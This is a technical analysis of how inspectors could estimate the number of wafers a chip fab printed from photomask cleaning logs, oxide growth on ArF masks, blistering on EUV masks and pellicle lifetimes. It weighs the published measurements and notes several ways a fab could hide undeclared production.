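Cleaning records are more informative about wafer counts for busy masks than for idle ones. Suppose the dose limit is 5,000 wafers and the time limit is 180 days. A mask that prints 5,000 wafers a month reaches the cleaning threshold after 23 days and the dose limit after 30. If its log shows a cleaning every 25 days, the time limit can't be the reason, and each interval probably represents between 3,750 and 5,000 wafers. Fourteen such intervals would imply between 52,500 and 70,000 wafers.

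Now suppose another mask prints only 100 wafers a month, or 1,200 a year. It will still need cleaning about twice a year because of the time limit. A mask that prints 600 a month, or 7,200 a year, will also stay below the dose threshold and be cleaned about twice a year. The two cleaning logs could look the same even though one mask printed six times as many wafers.

These estimates depend on knowing the limits that applied at the time. Samsung designed its system so that engineers could change the limits for new products, processes, machines or conditions. An inspector should ask for dated versions of the limits and the reason for each cleaning. If a fab recorded only the dates, a cleaning after 25 days might be the result of heavy use, a chance speck of dirt or a failed earlier cleaning.

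Samsung's schedule for wafer inspections could also help estimate how many wafers were made. Its software could require an inspection after either a number of batches or a length of time, as set by the engineers, and could count batches separately for each mask. If the limit was 20 batches of 25 wafers, 40 inspections would correspond to at most 20,000 wafers, provided the fab followed the rule. Cleanings are too rare to give such a fine estimate.

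### Particles on EUV masks

EUV masks have a different contamination problem. The scanner contains a little hydrogen, which helps keep its mirrors clean. EUV light turns some of the hydrogen into an electrically charged gas, which can release particles from surfaces inside the machine. *Defectivity Improvements Enabling HVM for EUV Scanners* (van de Kerkhof, Cloin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the number of particles rose more than a hundredfold when ASML engineers began testing with the EUV light on in 2016.

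In 2025, most EUV users had no pellicles to keep these particles off their masks, according to Fred Chen's *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles* (2025). Chen writes about lithography and is not the lead inventor of the Samsung system.

ASML measures particle contamination by inspecting a mask before and after a run of wafers. If three new particles appear over 750 wafers, the rate is 3 ÷ 750 × 10,000 = 40 particles per 10,000 wafers. Rates are much lower than on the early machines, but estimates still differ.

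| Source of the estimate | Particles added per 10,000 wafers | Wafers per added particle |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, before its improvements | Hundreds | Fewer than 100 |
| TSMC, by 2020 | Single digits | Roughly 1,100–10,000 |
| ASML's production target in 2019 | Fewer than 1 | More than 10,000 |
| Micron's assumption in 2025 | 0.5 | 20,000 |

The two TSMC rows come from TSMC's own account of its cleaning programme, and the Micron figure from Fred Chen's *Mask Contamination*. ASML's ultimate aim was about one particle a month, or one per 43,000 wafers at 10,000 wafers a week, Chen's rough figure for a busy scanner. In *EUV reticle defectivity* (2023), also from ASML, Brouns, Cloin and colleagues expected better control of electric charge to cut particle rates again, by more than half.

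Particle counts would give only a rough estimate of the number of wafers, even if the rate were known exactly, because particles arrive at random. If a mask picks up one particle per 20,000 wafers on average, ten particles suggest 200,000 wafers, with a 95 percent range of about 96,000 to 368,000.

The type of chip also affects how soon a fab cleans a mask. A large accelerator die fills the exposure field, so a particle that prints will ruin every die on the wafer. If the field holds six phone dies, the particle may ruin only one in six. The phone-chip maker might finish an urgent batch before cleaning the mask, but the accelerator maker would gain nothing by continuing. An accelerator mask could therefore be cleaned more times over the same number of wafers.

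TSMC also uses a dry cleaning method, which removes particles without water or chemicals. It introduced an automated version in all its 300 mm fabs in January 2020 and reports that its EUV masks now last longer. Dry cleaning further complicates the record, because it causes a different amount of wear from wet cleaning and an inspector would have to count the two separately.

Inspections might be a better guide than cleanings here too. KLA, which makes inspection machines, describes checking EUV masks after repeated use in production and checking printed wafers for repeating defects. Fred Chen suggests that fabs without pellicles may need to inspect a wafer every 100 wafers or so. At that rate, 20,000 wafers would leave about 200 inspection records but perhaps only one cleaning record. But inspections take time, so a fab may do fewer and accept the risk of spoiling more wafers.

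EUV masks also pick up a thin film of carbon and oxide when they sit in air. EUV light removes it while the scanner prints the first few wafers, whose features may be slightly the wrong width. These width errors could show that a mask had been idle before a particular batch, but not whether it had been idle for a week or a year.

### How many cleanings an EUV mask can survive

Cleaning chemicals can damage a mask, and if the damage accumulated predictably, an inspector could use it to check the number of cleanings in the log. Tests have given conflicting results on whether cleaning causes measurable damage.

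In *22X mask cleaning effects on EUV lithography process and lifetime*, George, Chen and colleagues tested two masks of the same construction at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They cleaned one repeatedly with standard acid-based chemistry and left the other uncleaned. After every few cleanings, they printed lines 36 and 40 nm wide with both masks on the same day, so that changes in the scanner or resist would affect both.

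After 22 cleanings, the cleaned mask performed about as well as the uncleaned one. Its exposure latitude, the range of light settings that still prints acceptable lines, was 22.8 percent for the 40 nm lines, compared with 21.3 percent for the uncleaned mask. Its depth of focus was 300 nm, compared with 334 nm, but the uncleaned mask's result varied between 155 and 336 nm during the study. A separate test plate lost no measurable reflectivity after 23 cleanings. Another test with a similar design found minimal degradation after 33 cleanings.

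Some estimates of mask lifetime are much longer. A paper in SPIE's *BACUS Newsletter* (2016) puts the expected lifetime of an EUV mask without a pellicle at up to 100 cleanings. SUSS, a maker of cleaning equipment, reports in *Extending the Ruthenium Capping Layer Life Time of Extreme Ultra-Violet Lithography Photomasks* that its process caused no shift in pattern width over 50 cleanings. Reflectivity changed by an average of 0.04 percent per cleaning, or 2.8 percent over 70.

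Micron's more recent results were worse. Nair and colleagues tested a mask through repeated cleanings in "EUV mask lifetime evaluation using stochastic process window through mask clean cycles" (SPIE, *Optical and EUV Nanolithography XXXVIII*, 2025). A stochastic process window is the range of focus and exposure settings that keeps random printing failures acceptably rare. According to Fred Chen's summary, a single cleaning affected the width and sidewalls of the pattern in a low-n absorber, a newer material that sharpens the image by shifting the phase of EUV light. After ten cleanings, some vulnerable two-dimensional features had lost significant depth of focus and exposure latitude, though Chen doesn't say how much.

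These results don't necessarily contradict the Berkeley ones. George and colleagues printed straight, fairly wide lines, and their uncertainty of about 2 nm could have hidden small changes. Micron looked at more demanding shapes and a newer absorber. The cleaning recipe also matters. George and colleagues mention an unpublished study in which deliberately aggressive cleaning made printed lines noticeably rougher. Chen cites a 2015 Samsung result that a standard acid mixture could change pattern widths after as few as ten cleanings, and a TSMC finding that oxygen can pass through the mask's protective ruthenium layer and make it peel.

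Chen combines Micron's assumption of one particle per 20,000 wafers with a limit of ten cleanings. Under these assumptions, a mask in constant use would need cleaning every two weeks and would wear out after about 20 weeks and 200,000 wafers. A mask for an accelerator printed on 12,000 wafers a month would last nearly 17 months. If a mask could survive 100 cleanings, it could print two million wafers.

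The Berkeley results suggest that an inspector couldn't reliably tell a mask cleaned 5 times from one cleaned 20 times by looking at simple printed lines. If Micron's result holds for other fabs, newer masks may retain clearer signs of cleaning. The inspector would still need measurements of the mask from when it was new, and test masks cleaned a known number of times with the same recipe.

### Checking a claim with a cleaning log

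Suppose SMIC says it retired an Ascend mask in January, but its records show cleanings in March, April and May, each followed by a new pellicle and a test batch. SMIC would have little reason to keep doing this for a mask it didn't intend to use again. A single cleaning in March would be much weaker evidence of continued use, because haze can grow in storage and SMIC might have cleaned the mask to keep it as a spare.

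SMIC might admit that the mask was in use but claim that it printed only 5,000 wafers in a year. If the log shows 14 cleanings that year, each triggered by the software because the mask had reached 75 percent of a 5,000-wafer dose limit, the mask printed at least 52,500 wafers, more than ten times the claim. SMIC could argue that the mask had an unusual haze problem and that staff entered the wrong reason for the cleanings. If so, it should have inspection images that show haze returning after only a few hundred wafers.

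A log with no cleanings is poor evidence that a mask was idle. Inotera aimed to print 70,000 wafers between cleanings. If SMIC's storage allowed it to do the same, a mask could print 11,000 wafers a month for more than six months without needing to be cleaned. With 60 dies per wafer and one in five working, those 70,000 wafers would yield 840,000 good dies, more than half of Huawei's target for 2026.

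## Permanent exposure damage in masks

A fab can edit its exposure counts and cleaning logs, but the light that prints the wafers also changes some masks in ways that ordinary cleaning doesn't undo. An inspector who could measure that change and convert it into a wafer count would depend much less on the fab's database. On ArF masks, the change is fairly easy to measure with machines that mask makers already own. Converting it into a wafer count is hard because the same amount of damage can come from 8,000 wafers or from well over 100,000.

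### How ArF light widens a pattern

Many ArF masks carry their pattern in a film of molybdenum silicide that usually also contains nitrogen and oxygen. The film lets through about 6 percent of the light in an attenuated phase-shift mask and blocks nearly all of it in an opaque version.

Both films oxidise under 193 nm light in moist air. In *Techniques for reducing degradation and/or modifying feature size of photomasks*, a patent assigned to IBM, Bartlau, Faure and Wagner (2013) explain that the light breaks up water vapour and produces strong oxidisers such as hydrogen peroxide. These attack the film, and the oxide grows outward from it, widening the lines on the mask and narrowing the gaps and holes between them. Engineers track this through the critical dimension (CD), the width of the smallest features they have to control.

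Light with a wavelength above about 240 nm doesn't produce these oxidisers. Masks for 248 nm scanners should therefore show hardly any growth, however many wafers they print.

The growth can be large for a mask. *Attenuated phase-shift mask with high tolerance for 193-nm radiation damage* (Yamazaki, Gorai and colleagues, 2012) shows a heavily exposed film with damage reaching about 20 nm in one direction and 13 nm in the other. Bartlau and colleagues could not remove such growth with two standard cleaning mixtures. Any chemical strong enough to strip the oxide would probably also attack the film beneath it.

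Older ArF masks use chrome, which ages differently. *Binary 193nm photomasks aging phenomenon study* (Dufaye, Sartelli and colleagues, 2011) examined chrome masks after volume production and found chromium oxide on the edges of the pattern. Some of the chrome can also spread onto the clear glass, where it blocks light. A standard cleaning at the mask shop usually removes this growth and restores the original pattern widths, though in one early case it restored them only slightly.

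A chrome mask therefore records, at best, its use since the last cleaning, like the Samsung counter that went back to zero. Electric fields can also move chrome, so careless handling could damage a mask that had never printed a wafer. Molybdenum silicide is the better material for an inspector because its growth survives cleaning, but it grows more slowly. *193-nm radiation durability study of MoSi binary mask and resulting lithographic performance* (Servin, Belledent and colleagues, 2011) reports that an earlier test found the opaque molybdenum silicide film less sensitive to radiation than chrome.

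### The STMicroelectronics test

The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, with the mask maker DNP and the inspection company KLA, tested whether phase-shift masks age enough to matter. *Study of aging behaviour on 193nm Phase Shift Masks* (Dufaye, Thivolle and colleagues, 2017) describes a mask with two identical dies, each carrying the contact holes for a 40 nm-class logic chip. The engineers exposed a strip of about 3 by 6 mm on one die to a 193 nm laser and kept the other die as a reference. They measured both dies before exposure, after 5 kJ/cm², after 10 kJ/cm² and after a final cleaning.

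They equated 10 kJ/cm² with more than 32,000 wafers. That is about 0.31 J/cm² per wafer, close to the 0.3 J/cm² in the earlier dose calculation.

The holes in the exposed strip shrank by nearly 7 nm during the first 5 kJ/cm² of exposure and by about 5 nm during the next 5 kJ/cm². The engineers put the total at about 11 nm, so these figures must be rounded. The holes in the reference die didn't change. The cleaning made no difference beyond the noise of the measuring tool.

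On printed wafers, the widths shifted by about 2.5 nm, roughly a quarter of the change on the mask, as expected from a scanner that shrinks the image fourfold. Most features still printed acceptably, but the most delicate ones had less room for error in focus and exposure than before. Dufaye and colleagues advise fabs to monitor phase-shift masks closely after they have printed 50,000 wafers. A mask for SMIC's hypothetical 11,000 Ascend wafers a month would reach that point in less than five months.

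KLA's inspection machine also detected the ageing. It divides the mask into blocks of about 100 by 200 µm and measures how much light each one transmits and reflects. The unevenness of the transmitted light rose from 0.3 to 4.1 percent of the average. An ordinary defect scan found 2 defects before the laser exposure and 385 afterwards, mostly in the small "assist" features that help the main pattern print.

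The brightness map adds no inspection time, and the software can compare a mask's current map with one made the day the mask arrived. A fab that uses this option may already have the baseline measurement an inspector would need.

Finally, the engineers cut up the test mask and a production mask that had printed 40,000 wafers. An electron microscope showed the same kind of molybdenum-silicon oxide on the sides of both masks' features. This matters more to an inspector than the laser results alone because it shows that ordinary production leaves the same kind of damage.

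### From nanometres to wafers

The simplest way to convert oxide growth into a wafer count is to assume that every wafer adds the same amount of oxide. If 32,000 wafers cause 11 nm of growth, each nanometre represents about 2,900 wafers. A mask with 5.5 nm of growth would then have printed about 16,000 wafers, and a measurement error of 1 nm would shift that estimate by about 2,900 wafers in either direction.

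An error of 18 percent would be good enough to catch a fab that had halved its declaration. But the STMicroelectronics mask grew less in the second half of the test than in the first, probably because the oxide that had already formed shielded the film. Bartlau and colleagues found that growth followed the square root of the dose:

growth = K × √dose

Here growth is in nanometres, dose is in kJ/cm², and K depends on the film and the air around it. If growth follows this rule, half the growth takes a quarter of the dose. If growth also reaches 11 nm at 32,000 wafers, the mask with 5.5 nm of growth would have printed 8,000 wafers, and the same 1 nm error would give a range of about 5,400 to 11,200.

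Yamazaki and colleagues, however, report a straight line. They tested at 40 percent humidity, while the IBM tests used about 20 percent. It isn't clear whether the humidity, the film or the range of doses explains the difference.

The table gives six conversions of the same 5.5 nm of growth. The IBM rows use the STMicroelectronics figure of 3,200 wafers per kJ/cm².

| Basis of the conversion | Wafers implied by 5.5 nm |
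|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics laser test, straight line | 16,000 |
| STMicroelectronics laser test, square root | 8,000 |
| STMicroelectronics production masks, straight line | 24,000 |
| STMicroelectronics production masks, square root | 16,500 |
| IBM formula, attenuated film, 20% humidity | 31,000 |
| IBM formula, opaque film, 20% humidity | 177,000 |

The two production rows differ from the laser rows because the laser test bench did about twice as much damage per unit of light as the scanners did. Dufaye and colleagues found that the bench caused 8 nm of growth after 5 kJ/cm², which equals 16,000 wafers by their own conversion, but real masks took 35,000 wafers to grow as much. An inspector who calibrated the method on that bench could therefore report 16,000 wafers for a mask that had printed 35,000.

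The IBM researchers similarly warn that the energy of their laser pulses may have affected the total damage. Each pulse delivered several orders of magnitude more energy per unit area than a pulse in a typical scanner. A slower test would be more realistic, but it could take years to reach the dose of a heavily used mask.

Humidity has the largest effect. Bartlau and colleagues saw little or no growth in very dry air, even at doses up to 100 kJ/cm². For one high-transmission film made by Hoya, K rose from less than 0.1 at 0.004 percent relative humidity to about 5 at 10 percent. That film would take about 3,900 wafers to grow 5.5 nm in the moister air and more than nine million in the drier air. No mask will print that many wafers, so in practice a mask in very dry air would show almost no growth.

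Many fabs supply dry air to their scanners and mask stores to prevent haze. In 2012 Yamazaki and colleagues thought it too expensive to convert every scanner to dry air, and the STMicroelectronics production masks were clearly exposed to enough moisture to cause growth. An inspector at SMIC would need to know how humid each scanner was while the mask was in it. That information would come from the fab's own records, so the physical evidence would still depend partly on the database it was meant to check. A fab that wanted to hide wafers could also print them on its driest scanner.

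Growth also depends on the film. Under the same conditions, K was 1.77 for IBM's attenuated film and 0.74 for its opaque film. Because the dose depends on the square of the growth, confusing the two films would change the dose estimate by a factor of nearly six. Knowing only the general type of film is not enough either. At 10 kJ/cm², the formula gives 5.6 nm of growth for IBM's attenuated film, about half of what STMicroelectronics measured on its own phase-shift mask.

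Mask makers have also worked to reduce the damage. Yamazaki and colleagues, at the mask maker Toppan and the blank supplier Shin-Etsu, cut it by about 40 percent by changing the composition of their film. If damage is proportional to the number of wafers exposed, 5.5 nm on the improved film would indicate 26,700 wafers instead of 16,000. Choo, Seo and Lim (2014) suppressed the growth by treating the film with plasma or heating it in a furnace, so two masks from the same batch of blanks could age differently if the shop treated only one. Nozawa and colleagues at Hoya looked for a new film that would resist both light and chemicals.

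Fabs have good commercial reasons to buy these films, which also weaken the inspector's evidence because they protect the masks. Bartlau and colleagues say that the average feature on an advanced mask typically has to stay within 3 nm of its target. By their formula, IBM's attenuated film would reach that limit after about 9,000 wafers at 20 percent humidity.

The same 3 nm tolerance applies to new masks, so a mask's width can be off by that much in either direction before it is used. If the inspector knew only the intended width, this would add an error of up to about 8,700 wafers, at 2,900 wafers per nanometre. A measurement from the mask shop would remove most of this error, if the inspector trusted it.

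A better solution might be a small test pattern on every mask, just outside the area that the scanner illuminates. The inspector could compare it with an identical pattern inside the area, much as STMicroelectronics compared its two dies. The unlit pattern might age a little, since Bartlau and colleagues believe ozone from the laser's path can cause some growth far from the beam. The inspector would also have to compare many places, because a production mask that had printed 22,000 wafers showed more growth near the edges than in the centre.

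### What the growth can still prove

Growth is better evidence that a fab used a mask than of how much the fab used it. If SMIC says that a mask is an unused spare, but its illuminated holes have shrunk by 8 nm and its unlit ones haven't changed, the claim is almost certainly false. But a mask with no growth isn't necessarily unused, because it might have printed 50,000 wafers in dry air.

Comparing two copies of the same mask avoids some of the calibration problems. Suppose SMIC says that two copies have printed equal numbers of wafers since they were new, and both have the same film and have been used in the same scanners. If one has grown by 4 nm and the other by 8 nm, the second has received twice as much light if growth is proportional to exposure, and four times as much if growth follows the square root of exposure. The inspector couldn't tell how many wafers either copy had printed,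 but SMIC would have to explain the difference.

A determined fab could forge the damage. Bartlau and colleagues propose using a laser in moist air to widen features on masks that were manufactured with the wrong widths. The same process could make a new mask look old. Their test laser produced about 1 watt and would need about 16 days to deliver 10 kJ/cm² to a full 104 by 132 mm pattern. A fab could then give inspectors the aged plate as its worn-out mask and keep the real one for undeclared production.

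Removing the damage looks harder, but some of it may not be permanent. *Study of ArF phase shift masks radiation damage induced scum defect* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) describes a related deposit that ordinary wet cleaning generally left in place. A dry treatment combined with a wet process removed it. This doesn't show that the same treatment would restore widened features, but inspectors would have to test whether it could before relying on those features.

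### Damage to EUV masks

EUV masks have a different structure and suffer different damage. The hydrogen that helps keep the scanner's mirrors clean can enter the mask under EUV light and collect between its layers. If enough builds up, it can push the top layer away from the mask's mirror and form a blister. One mask developed bulges after about 40,000 wafers on an ASML NXE:3300 scanner.

In *Boosting blister formation on EUV masks by hydrogen and water vapor*, Hayase, Ishida and colleagues at the University of Hyogo and the blank maker AGC measured how much light it takes to cause blisters. They exposed fragments of mask blanks and finished photomasks to an intense EUV beam, including some blanks whose adhesion they had deliberately weakened.

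| Sample | Hydrogen pressure | Water vapour added | Dose at first blister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened blank | 70 Pa | No | 230 kJ/cm² |
| Weakened blank | 15 Pa | No | 500 kJ/cm² |
| Weakened blank | 5 Pa | No | No blister in 8 hours |
| Weakened blank | 5 Pa | Yes | 622 kJ/cm² |
| Standard blank | 70 Pa | Yes | No blister by 986 kJ/cm² |
| Photomask | 5 Pa | No | 179 kJ/cm² |
| Photomask | 5 Pa | Yes | 109 kJ/cm² |

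A trace of water vapour cut the dose needed to blister the photomask by 39 percent. The rate of exposure seemed to matter less than it did for ArF masks, though the team made only one comparison. Reducing the beam's intensity by about 40 percent changed the blister dose for a weakened blank by only about 5 percent.

A rough calculation converts these doses to wafer counts. Suppose a layer needs 40 mJ/cm² at the wafer and 80 exposures per wafer, and the mask and the six mirrors after it each reflect two-thirds of the light. About 6 percent of the light that strikes the mask would reach the wafer, so each wafer would expose the mask to about 3.3 J/cm². The photomask would then blister after about 33,000 wafers with water vapour or 54,000 without it. The standard blank would still have no blisters after almost 300,000 wafers.

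The bulges at 40,000 wafers fall between the first two figures, but this may be a coincidence, since the masks came from different makers and the assumed doses are rough. It matters more to an inspector that one mask can blister many times sooner than another. A blistered mask has probably had heavy use, but an inspector can infer little from a smooth surface about how many wafers the mask has printed.

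Blisters may also appear too suddenly to gauge how much a mask has been used. *A couple of interesting EUV defect reports from SPIE this week* reproduces an abstract about an experiment on 50 nm silicon nitride films, similar to those in pellicles. The researchers had expected blisters to grow gradually, but they formed abruptly and in different sizes. If masks behave the same way, an inspector could find no blisters after 30,000 wafers and several after 35,000, with no measurable change in between.

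Smaller changes might provide a more continuous record. EBL2, a machine at the Dutch research organisation TNO, can give a mask the equivalent of 10,000 wafers of exposure in less than a day. Experiments there showed that EUV light removes the film of carbon and oxide that forms on a mask in storage, even centimetres away from the beam. The film grows back in air, but a heavily exposed spot can still reflect EUV light differently several weeks later.

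Reflectivity gives some information about a mask's exposure, but researchers don't yet know how to convert it into a dose. Hayase and colleagues found that reflectivity at the exposed spot rose by about 4 percent on one blank exposed in hydrogen alone, but by only about 0.5 percent on another exposed in hydrogen with water vapour. Cleaning can also damage the same parts of the mask, for example by making the ruthenium layer peel, as Fred Chen describes.

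Researchers are still developing the measurements. The mask-life session in SPIE's *Photomask Technology 2025* (2025), the proceedings of a September conference, includes the first experimental test of using a voltage to speed up ageing at EBL2. *Actualizing EUV mask model during a reticle's life through TEM/EDX analysis* (Jonckheere, Richard and colleagues, 2025), from the same session, uses electron microscopy and X-ray analysis to update the model of an EUV mask as it ages. Lithographers use such models to predict what a mask will print. An inspector would have to work backwards, inferring the number of exposures from the changes in the mask.

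Many of the best instruments can't hold a whole mask. Researchers have developed a way to cut up exposed EUV blanks for analysis without visibly altering the surface, but a fab is unlikely to let anyone cut up a mask it still needs.

### What reactor graphite has that masks lack

The graphite method from nuclear inspections is a useful standard because its developers also could not trust the logbook. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* (2004) explains that analysts can estimate a reactor's total plutonium production without a detailed operating history, although having one makes the estimate more precise. Mask growth does not yet meet this standard, because an estimate made without the humidity history could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in the worst case.

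Graphite is also a better record than a mask for physical reasons. Neutrons change its boron isotope ratios at a rate that doesn't depend on the weather or on who manufactured the blocks, and the ratios stay the same after the reactor shuts down. Analysts do have to guard against stray boron contaminating a sample. But reactor operators have no commercial reason to slow the isotope change, whereas chipmakers have spent years trying to stop their masks from ageing.

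In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, analysts used the graphite method to estimate the lifetime plutonium production of a reactor at a Welsh power station before they knew what the operator had declared. Mask researchers have worked in the easier direction. Dufaye and colleagues already knew the dose and the wafer counts when they measured the growth.

The mask method would need a similar blind test before inspectors could use it. A fab with reliable logs could lend a laboratory 20 used masks and withhold their histories. The laboratory would estimate how many wafers each mask had printed before the fab opened its logs. If the estimates were usually within 20 percent of the logged counts, inspectors could use the method to challenge a declaration. If they were often wrong by a factor of three, inspectors should use the growth only to tell used masks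 from unused ones.

Before such a test, the laboratory would need reference masks made from the same film as the masks being tested. Bartlau and colleagues describe a calibration in which they measure lines and spaces across a test mask, expose different areas to doses from 0 to about 100 kJ/cm² at several humidity levels, measure again and fit K to the results. The laboratory would also have to run some exposures slowly, at the pulse energy of a real scanner, to correct for the extra damage that test lasers cause. It would have to repeat the work whenever a supplier changed the film.

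TNO could do this for EUV masks. According to its *Semicon equipment lifetime* (2024), it independently tests new mask materials under accelerated EUV conditions and keeps the details confidential. If a material passes, ASML gives the chipmaker a waiver to use it in ASML scanners. An agreement could require a similar test before a fab used a new film on accelerator masks, with a sample kept for inspectors. SMIC's ArF masks would need an equivalent arrangement, and SMIC and its suppliers would have to agree to provide samples.

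Even with perfect calibration, inspectors can't measure the damage to a missing mask. Unlike a reactor core, a mask can be shredded in a few minutes, and fabs have ordinary reasons to shred worn-out masks. Suppose SMIC wears out four copies of one mask, each after 60,000 wafers, then destroys one and says that a technician dropped it on its first day. Measurements of the other three would account for 180,000 wafers and miss 60,000. To prevent this, inspectors would need to register each mask when the mask shop made it and take custody of it when the fab retired it.

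## Pellicle wear and replacement

A fab may keep a mask for years but replace its pellicle many times. An inspector could estimate output by counting used pellicles if each one lasted for a known number of wafers. ArF pellicles last so long that fabs almost always replace them for reasons other than wear, so counting them doesn't work. Counting EUV pellicles is more promising because they can wear out in days, but many fabs print with EUV masks without pellicles, and published lifetimes vary widely.

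### ArF pellicles outlast the interval between cleanings

ArF pellicles use a film of fluoropolymer, a plastic related to Teflon. Sakurai, Shirasaki and colleagues (1999), in *Pellicle for ArF excimer laser photolithography*, chose fluoropolymer because it can let through more than 99.5 percent of 193 nm light. They estimated that their film would last for 70 kJ/cm² of exposure, equivalent to 480,000 wafers of 300 mm diameter.

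That works out to about 0.15 J/cm² per wafer, half the 0.3 J/cm² assumed earlier for the mask. Part of the difference may come from the pattern, which blocks some of the light before it reaches the pellicle. Even at 0.3 J/cm², the film would last 233,000 wafers. An Ascend mask that printed 11,000 wafers a month would take 21 months to reach that total and more than three and a half years to reach 480,000.

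The film wears out because the laser slowly etches its surface, leaving it thinner, rougher and less transparent, although Sakurai and colleagues found that the remaining polymer hadn't changed chemically. Miyazaki, Uematsu and Ogawa (1999), in *Impact of pellicle damage on patterning characteristics in ArF lithography*, also found that the film lost thickness while its optical properties stayed the same. The thinner film slightly distorts the light waves passing through it. Miyazaki and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent change in transmission would shift the width of a printed feature by 0.6 nm, and that the latest pellicles would last more than a year. Both papers predate the use of ArF in volume production, so the pellicle lifetimes they give are forecasts.

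Haze usually forces a replacement much sooner. After installing dry storage, Inotera aimed to print 70,000 wafers before a mask's first cleaning. A fab that cleaned at that interval would replace the pellicle six times before the mask had printed 480,000 wafers. An ArF pellicle costs only about $600 (Nenni, *TSMC Repurposing Old Fabs to Bring EUV Pellicle Production In-House*), so a fab has little reason to save an old one.

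The number of ArF pellicles a fab uses therefore mostly reflects how often it cleans its masks, and is an equally poor estimate of output. An inspector who treated the pellicle and cleaning counts as separate evidence would be using the same evidence twice. Pellicle invoices could still help check a cleaning log. If SMIC's log showed five full cleanings of an Ascend mask, but an outside firm had billed SMIC for mounting 14 pellicles on that mask, the log would probably be missing some cleanings.

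### How EUV pellicles fail

An EUV pellicle absorbs some of the light each time it crosses the membrane. The scanner contains too little gas to carry much of the heat away, so the membrane gets hot. AnandTech's *EUV Pellicles Ready For Fabs, Expected to Boost Chip Yields and Sizes* gives a temperature of 600 °C, which was too much for an early polysilicon type. Nenni writes that local temperatures can approach 1,000 °C with a 400 W light source.

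Pellicle makers have since turned to metal silicide and carbon nanotubes. Metal silicide, a compound of a metal and silicon, forms a continuous membrane. Carbon nanotubes, sheets of carbon one atom thick rolled into tubes, form a fine mesh that stops particles but lets more light through.

The hydrogen plasma (charged gas) that keeps a scanner's mirrors clean also slowly turns the carbon in a nanotube pellicle into gases such as methane. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) gives the hydrogen pressure in a scanner as roughly 5 Pa, about one twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure.

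*Comparison of H2 and He carbon cleaning mechanisms* (2013) describes plasma as much more efficient at removing carbon than hydrogen atoms alone. The carbon was amorphous (its atoms had no regular order), so carbon nanotubes may erode at a different rate. But a laboratory that exposed a pellicle only to hydrogen atoms could easily overestimate how long the pellicle would last.

Coating a pellicle's carbon nanotubes can protect them, but it blocks some light. *Characterization of CNT based pellicles for EUV lithography* (Lima, Ueda and colleagues, 2022) reports that uncoated films let through 97 percent of the light and coated ones as little as 93 percent. Because light crosses the pellicle on its way to the mask and again on its way back, the mask would return 94 percent of its usual light through the uncoated film and 86 percent through the least transparent coated one. A fab might accept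 a shorter pellicle life to avoid slowing a very expensive scanner.

Pellicles can also break before they wear out. Timmermans, Brems and Gallagher (2024) attribute the risk of rupture to heat, uneven tension, plasma damage and the pressure changes when a scanner loads or unloads a mask, among other causes. A fab that swaps masks often might therefore break more pellicles than one that leaves the same mask in place for days, even if both print the same number of wafers. According to Electronic Design, silicide pellicles shatter like glass when they break, which can stop the scanner.

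### Laboratory hours and production wafers

In 2025 the Korean pellicle maker S&S Tech published lifetimes for silicide and nanotube pellicles, which Fred Chen summarises. Choi, Park and Hong tested a silicide membrane with a 400 W source in *Development and optimization of metal silicide EUV pellicle for 400W EUV lithography* (2025). Its transmission fell from 92 to 90 percent in four hours, and it ruptured after five. In a paper in SPIE's *International Conference on Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography 2025*, N. H. Lee and colleagues reported that a nanotube pellicle lasted 13 hours in a scanner environment. That pellicle needed a special surface treatment and a coating. In a separate test with reactive hydrogen, nanotubes had begun to degrade after three hours.

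These hours are difficult to convert into wafers. At 150 wafers an hour, a scanner prints 750 wafers in five hours and 1,950 in 13. But a scanner sweeps a narrow strip of light across the mask, so any one point on the pellicle is unlit most of the time. If the strip covers a sixteenth of the pattern and the laboratory lit one spot continuously, five hours of light would correspond to about 12,000 wafers, and 13 hours to about 31,000. An inspector would need to know how the laboratory lit the membrane before using either conversion.

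Lima and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting a dose. Their coated nanotube films survived as much light as they would receive while a 600 W scanner exposed 32,000 wafers. The films weren't used to print those wafers, though, and a production pellicle also has to survive repeated loading.

Published tests in real scanners have been shorter. *Progress in imaging performance with EUV pellicles* (Piliego, Ricken and colleagues, 2019) describes exposing up to 3,000 wafers through a pellicle and checking the printed features during the test. Engineers have also run nanotube pellicles in an ASML scanner for up to 3,000 wafers. Tests of this length can show how fast a pellicle changes but may end long before it fails.

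The most useful production figure, about 5,000 wafers for a nanotube pellicle, is second-hand. It comes from *CNT Pellicles Explained*, a January 2026 post by silentvalue, an investor who has bet on Canatu, which makes nanotube membranes. The post attributes the figure to an unnamed ASML-related paper from late 2025. It also quotes someone, presumably an ASML engineer, who describes lowering the hydrogen pressure in the scanner and hearing about pellicles from customers.

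The figure may come from "0.33 NA EUV systems for high-volume manufacturing", an invited paper in the same SPIE volume as Lee's. Only ASML makes such systems, and the conference took place in September 2025. But this is a guess based on the title and date, so an inspector should ask ASML for the figure and the conditions behind it. An investor in nanotubes also has some interest in a low figure, because customers buy more pellicles when they wear out sooner.

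According to Chen, an analyst firm reported in January 2025 that TSMC was reluctant to use EUV pellicles because it had to replace them every three or four days, at more than $10,000 each. At 1,500 wafers a day, a pellicle in constant use would last for 4,500 to 6,000 wafers, which agrees well with silentvalue's figure. At the 4,000 wafers a day that silentvalue estimates for today's scanners, it would last for 12,000 to 16,000. The report could therefore support either a short life or one close to the 20,000 wafers that silentvalue cites from off-line tests.

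| Pellicle | Kind of evidence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Metal silicide | Test at 400 W | Rupture after 5 hours |
| Coated nanotubes | Test in a scanner environment | 13 hours |
| Coated nanotubes | Laboratory dose | Survived the equivalent of 32,000 wafers |
| Nanotubes | Off-line tests cited by silentvalue | Up to 20,000 wafers |
| Nanotubes | Unnamed paper cited by silentvalue | About 5,000 wafers |
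| TSMC's pellicles, material not given | Analyst report cited by Chen | Replacement every 3–4 days |

Misreading "exposure" can cause a large error. silentvalue uses the word for a mask pass, but a scanner engineer may use it for a single field. A pellicle that lasted only 20,000 field exposures would wear out after 250 wafers at 80 fields each.

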